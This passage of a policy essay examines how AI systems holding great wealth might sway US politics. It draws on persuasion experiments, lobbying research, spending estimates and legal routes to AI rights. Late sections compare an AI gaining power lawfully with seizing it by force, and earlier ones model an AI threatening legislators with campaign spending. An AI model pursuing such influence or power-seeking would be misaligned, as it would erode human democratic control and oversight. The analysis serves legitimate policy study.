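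However, the researchers paid people to take part in these conversations. Joshua Kalla, who ran the canvassing experiments with Broockman, has since tested a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant topic to come up. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Some other participants used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation openly meant to persuade them.

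| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change could easily be due to chance. About 40% of users in the hidden persuasion group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to provoke a backlash.

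A rich sponsor could try to get around this problem by paying voters for their attention. Suppose it paid a million of a state's 10 million voters $20 each to discuss a ballot measure with an AI system. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If each conversation had the 21-point effect and 40% of it lasted until the vote, the sponsor would gain 84,000 votes for $20 million. That could move the margin by about 1.7 points, about two-thirds of Proposition 42's lead.

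This estimate is probably too high, since it combines results from two experiments and assumes that ordinary voters would respond like research volunteers. Opponents could also pay for conversations. Paying people to vote is illegal, and some states might consider paying them to listen too similar to vote buying.

Officials may have trouble telling whether a letter comes from a person. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment that sent state legislators letters written by students and by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rates differed by only 2%. But a reply doesn't show that a letter changed a legislator's vote, and legislators will probably pay less attention to letters once they know that anyone can produce thousands of them.

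### What stands in the way

AI systems cannot vote or hold office, so they would need people to act for them. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires company directors to be human. Anyone who gave an AI system's money to a candidate as their own could be violating the federal ban on contributions in another person's name. The people holding the money could keep it. If a trustee with $10 billion stopped following an AI system's advice, the AI could not sue, and a court would probably treat the trustee as someone who had simply stopped using a piece of software.

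AI-run businesses would also lack some of the political resources that ordinary companies have. Employees' votes were the largest part of Bombardini and Trebbi's total for big companies, and a business with hardly any human workers would have few to offer. In Battaglini and colleagues' study, major donors seemed to matter because of their social networks. An AI system might build such a network, but wealth alone would not provide one.

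Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. A single clause in a tax bill might escape notice, but a trillion dollars under AI control would not, and any bill it was used to influence could become prominent. More than half of American voters already think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Politicians might gain more by attacking an AI system's money than by accepting it, and Talarico tried to benefit from attacking Musk's money in this way.

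Rivals would have the same tools. Nay notes that AI could make lobbying more affordable for nonprofits and individuals. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) imagines AI systems that learn a citizen's views and act on them. If an AI proxy could find a clause that costs its user $7 a year, as the sugar programme did, and write to Congress for a few cents, many more people might object. But if both sides had equally good AI lobbyists, the side with more money or better connections would still have an advantage.

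Legislators can also use AI, which may weaken lobbyists' influence over them, because an office that can draft and check its own amendments needs less of the free help that Hall and Deardorff describe. However, whoever supplies the AI might then influence the law without lobbying. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* reports that a Brazilian municipality passed the first known AI-written law in 2023. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulation limits the use of AI in drafting laws.

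Legislatures could act before AI systems have much wealth. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws denying AI systems legal personhood. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, but they expect such rules to delay the problem rather than solve it. Companies would profit from evading the rules, and countries that refused to adopt them might grow faster. The AI industry's super PACs would probably oppose any rule that made its products less valuable.

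### What a trillion dollars could buy

Suppose an AI system controlled companies worth $1 trillion, with annual revenue equal to a third of their value. At Bombardini and Trebbi's figure of 0.05% of revenue, the companies would spend about $167 million a year on politics.

Musk gave up to $515 million in the 2026 election cycle. His fortune changes with share prices, but if it was between $500 billion and $1 trillion, that was 0.05% to 0.1% of it. The table applies these rates, and two higher ones, to a $1 trillion fortune.

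| Rate of spending | Amount over two years | Compared with the $11.9 billion projected for the 2026 federal elections |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies' share of revenue | $333 million | 3% |
| Musk's share of wealth | $515 million to $1.03 billion | 4 to 9% |
| 1% of wealth | $10 billion | 84% |
| All income from a 5% annual return | $100 billion | More than 8 times |

If the AI system spent on politics at the rates companies and Musk have chosen, it would be one very large donor among several. But it could match all spending on the 2026 federal elections with about three months of investment income. The Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $16.7 billion on state and federal races in 2022, which the system could match with about four months of income.

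Spending eight times as much as everyone else would bring less than eight times the influence. If returns fell as quickly as in Buzard and colleagues' model of company lobbying, spending 1,000 times as much would bring about ten times the benefit. Election spending has limits too. Senator John Cornyn of Texas lost his 2026 primary to Ken Paxton even though, the Washington Examiner reports, Republicans and their allies spent more than $100 million trying to save him. Voters have limited attention, many will not abandon their party, and a huge campaign gives opponents a reason to organise.

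Nobody has spent on this scale, though, and threats might work differently. An AI system with $100 billion could spend $100 million against every member of the House and every senator up for re-election, at a cost of about $47 billion. Members could have defeated a threat from the sugar PACs by all refusing, because the PACs would have run out of money, but this AI system could afford to oppose them all.

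If an AI system could sway legislators by threatening to spend against them, it could gain broad control over legislation. But Sherrod Brown won in 2026 despite about $64 million of crypto spending on his race, and an attack funded by an AI system might even help its target.

### Changing the rules from both sides

California's Proposition 42 added protection for wealth to the state constitution, while Montana's Initiative 194 took away corporations' power to spend on elections. Voters can therefore restrict the political use of wealth with the same kind of power that wealthy interests use to protect it.

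Proposition 42's backers could appeal to voters' concern for their own savings, and an AI system would likewise need an interest it shared with voters. A measure to protect AI-held assets would probably fail, but one to protect all company property from seizure might pass, because pension funds own shares too. Initiative 194, if it survives in court, would stop an AI-run company from spending on Montana's elections, but not a rich person who took an AI system's advice.

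At the federal level, timing would matter a great deal. AI systems without constitutional protection would need to win in 38 states to add it by amendment, but once they had it, allies in only 13 states could block an amendment to remove it.

The Supreme Court could also extend protection without an amendment. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that corporations could own property and sue long before *Citizens United* confirmed their free speech rights. In 2014 the Court also gave privately held corporations religious rights. Property rights could lead to political rights for AI systems in the same way. But the courts let Congress bar foreigners from spending on elections, even though foreigners may own American property. Much would depend on whether judges thought an AI system was more like a corporation or a foreigner.

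AI systems might not need American legal recognition first. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), there is little doubt that a state could give them some form of legal personality, and other states would probably recognise it. A small country that wanted the business could then let AI systems own companies with investments in the United States. If American law treated those companies as foreign, they could lobby but not spend money on federal elections.

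### Lawful influence instead of seizing power

Some people think AI systems with modest goals would rather gain influence lawfully than seize power. A reply to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that an AI system could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy what it wants. Seizing power would take a lot of effort and resources, and other AI systems might join humans in resisting it.

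The argument depends on the AI system's goal. Suppose it has a 50% chance of succeeding lawfully and a 10% chance of succeeding by force, and gets nothing if it fails. If its goal is only to get enough computing power to finish a project, either route could provide it, so the lawful route is better because it is five times as likely to succeed. If its goal is to control most of the world's resources and it could lawfully obtain at most 1% of them, force is better, because a 10% chance of getting most of them is worth more than a 50% chance of getting 1%.

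The evidence on lobbying suggests that an AI system with wealth could plausibly have a good chance of achieving some modest goals, such as a favourable clause on electricity prices. It gives less reason to expect success in winning the right to own property, which the reply treats as a first step, because granting that right would redefine what is lawful and involve a very public fight. An AI system could avoid the fight by leaving its wealth with people, but it would then have to trust them.

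In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans should grant some of these rights in advance. Under current law, they argue, humans and advanced AI systems would each do best by disempowering the other, even though both would lose from the conflict. Letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm would allow many small exchanges, which would give each side something to lose by attacking, though they do not think all rights would have this effect.

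Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems that owned property would have reason to uphold property law, because seizing human property would make their own less secure. According to the blog RNWY, he compares this to Alaska, whose wealth the other 49 states could take by constitutional amendment but don't. Assadi also thinks that AI systems would choose to give their earnings to their creators only if they shared their creators' aims. If creators did receive those earnings, much of the political power would belong to the owners of AI companies, who can already vote and donate.

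Assadi accepts that the argument fails if AI systems would gain by switching to different rules, such as property rights for AI systems alone. If they gained enough influence over legislatures and courts, they could change the law to exclude humans, so a preference for lawful methods would not by itself protect people.

Restricting AI ownership, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, would make it harder for AI systems to gain control over law, but would also leave them with less to gain from obeying it. One compromise is to apply the rules for foreigners, so that AI systems could own property and lobby under strict disclosure but could not pay for election campaigns. Such rules would be better at preventing broad control of legislation than quiet gains in particular provisions. They would also need to cover people and companies acting for AI systems, and the cases of American Pacific International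 Capital and David Rivera show how hard that can be to enforce.
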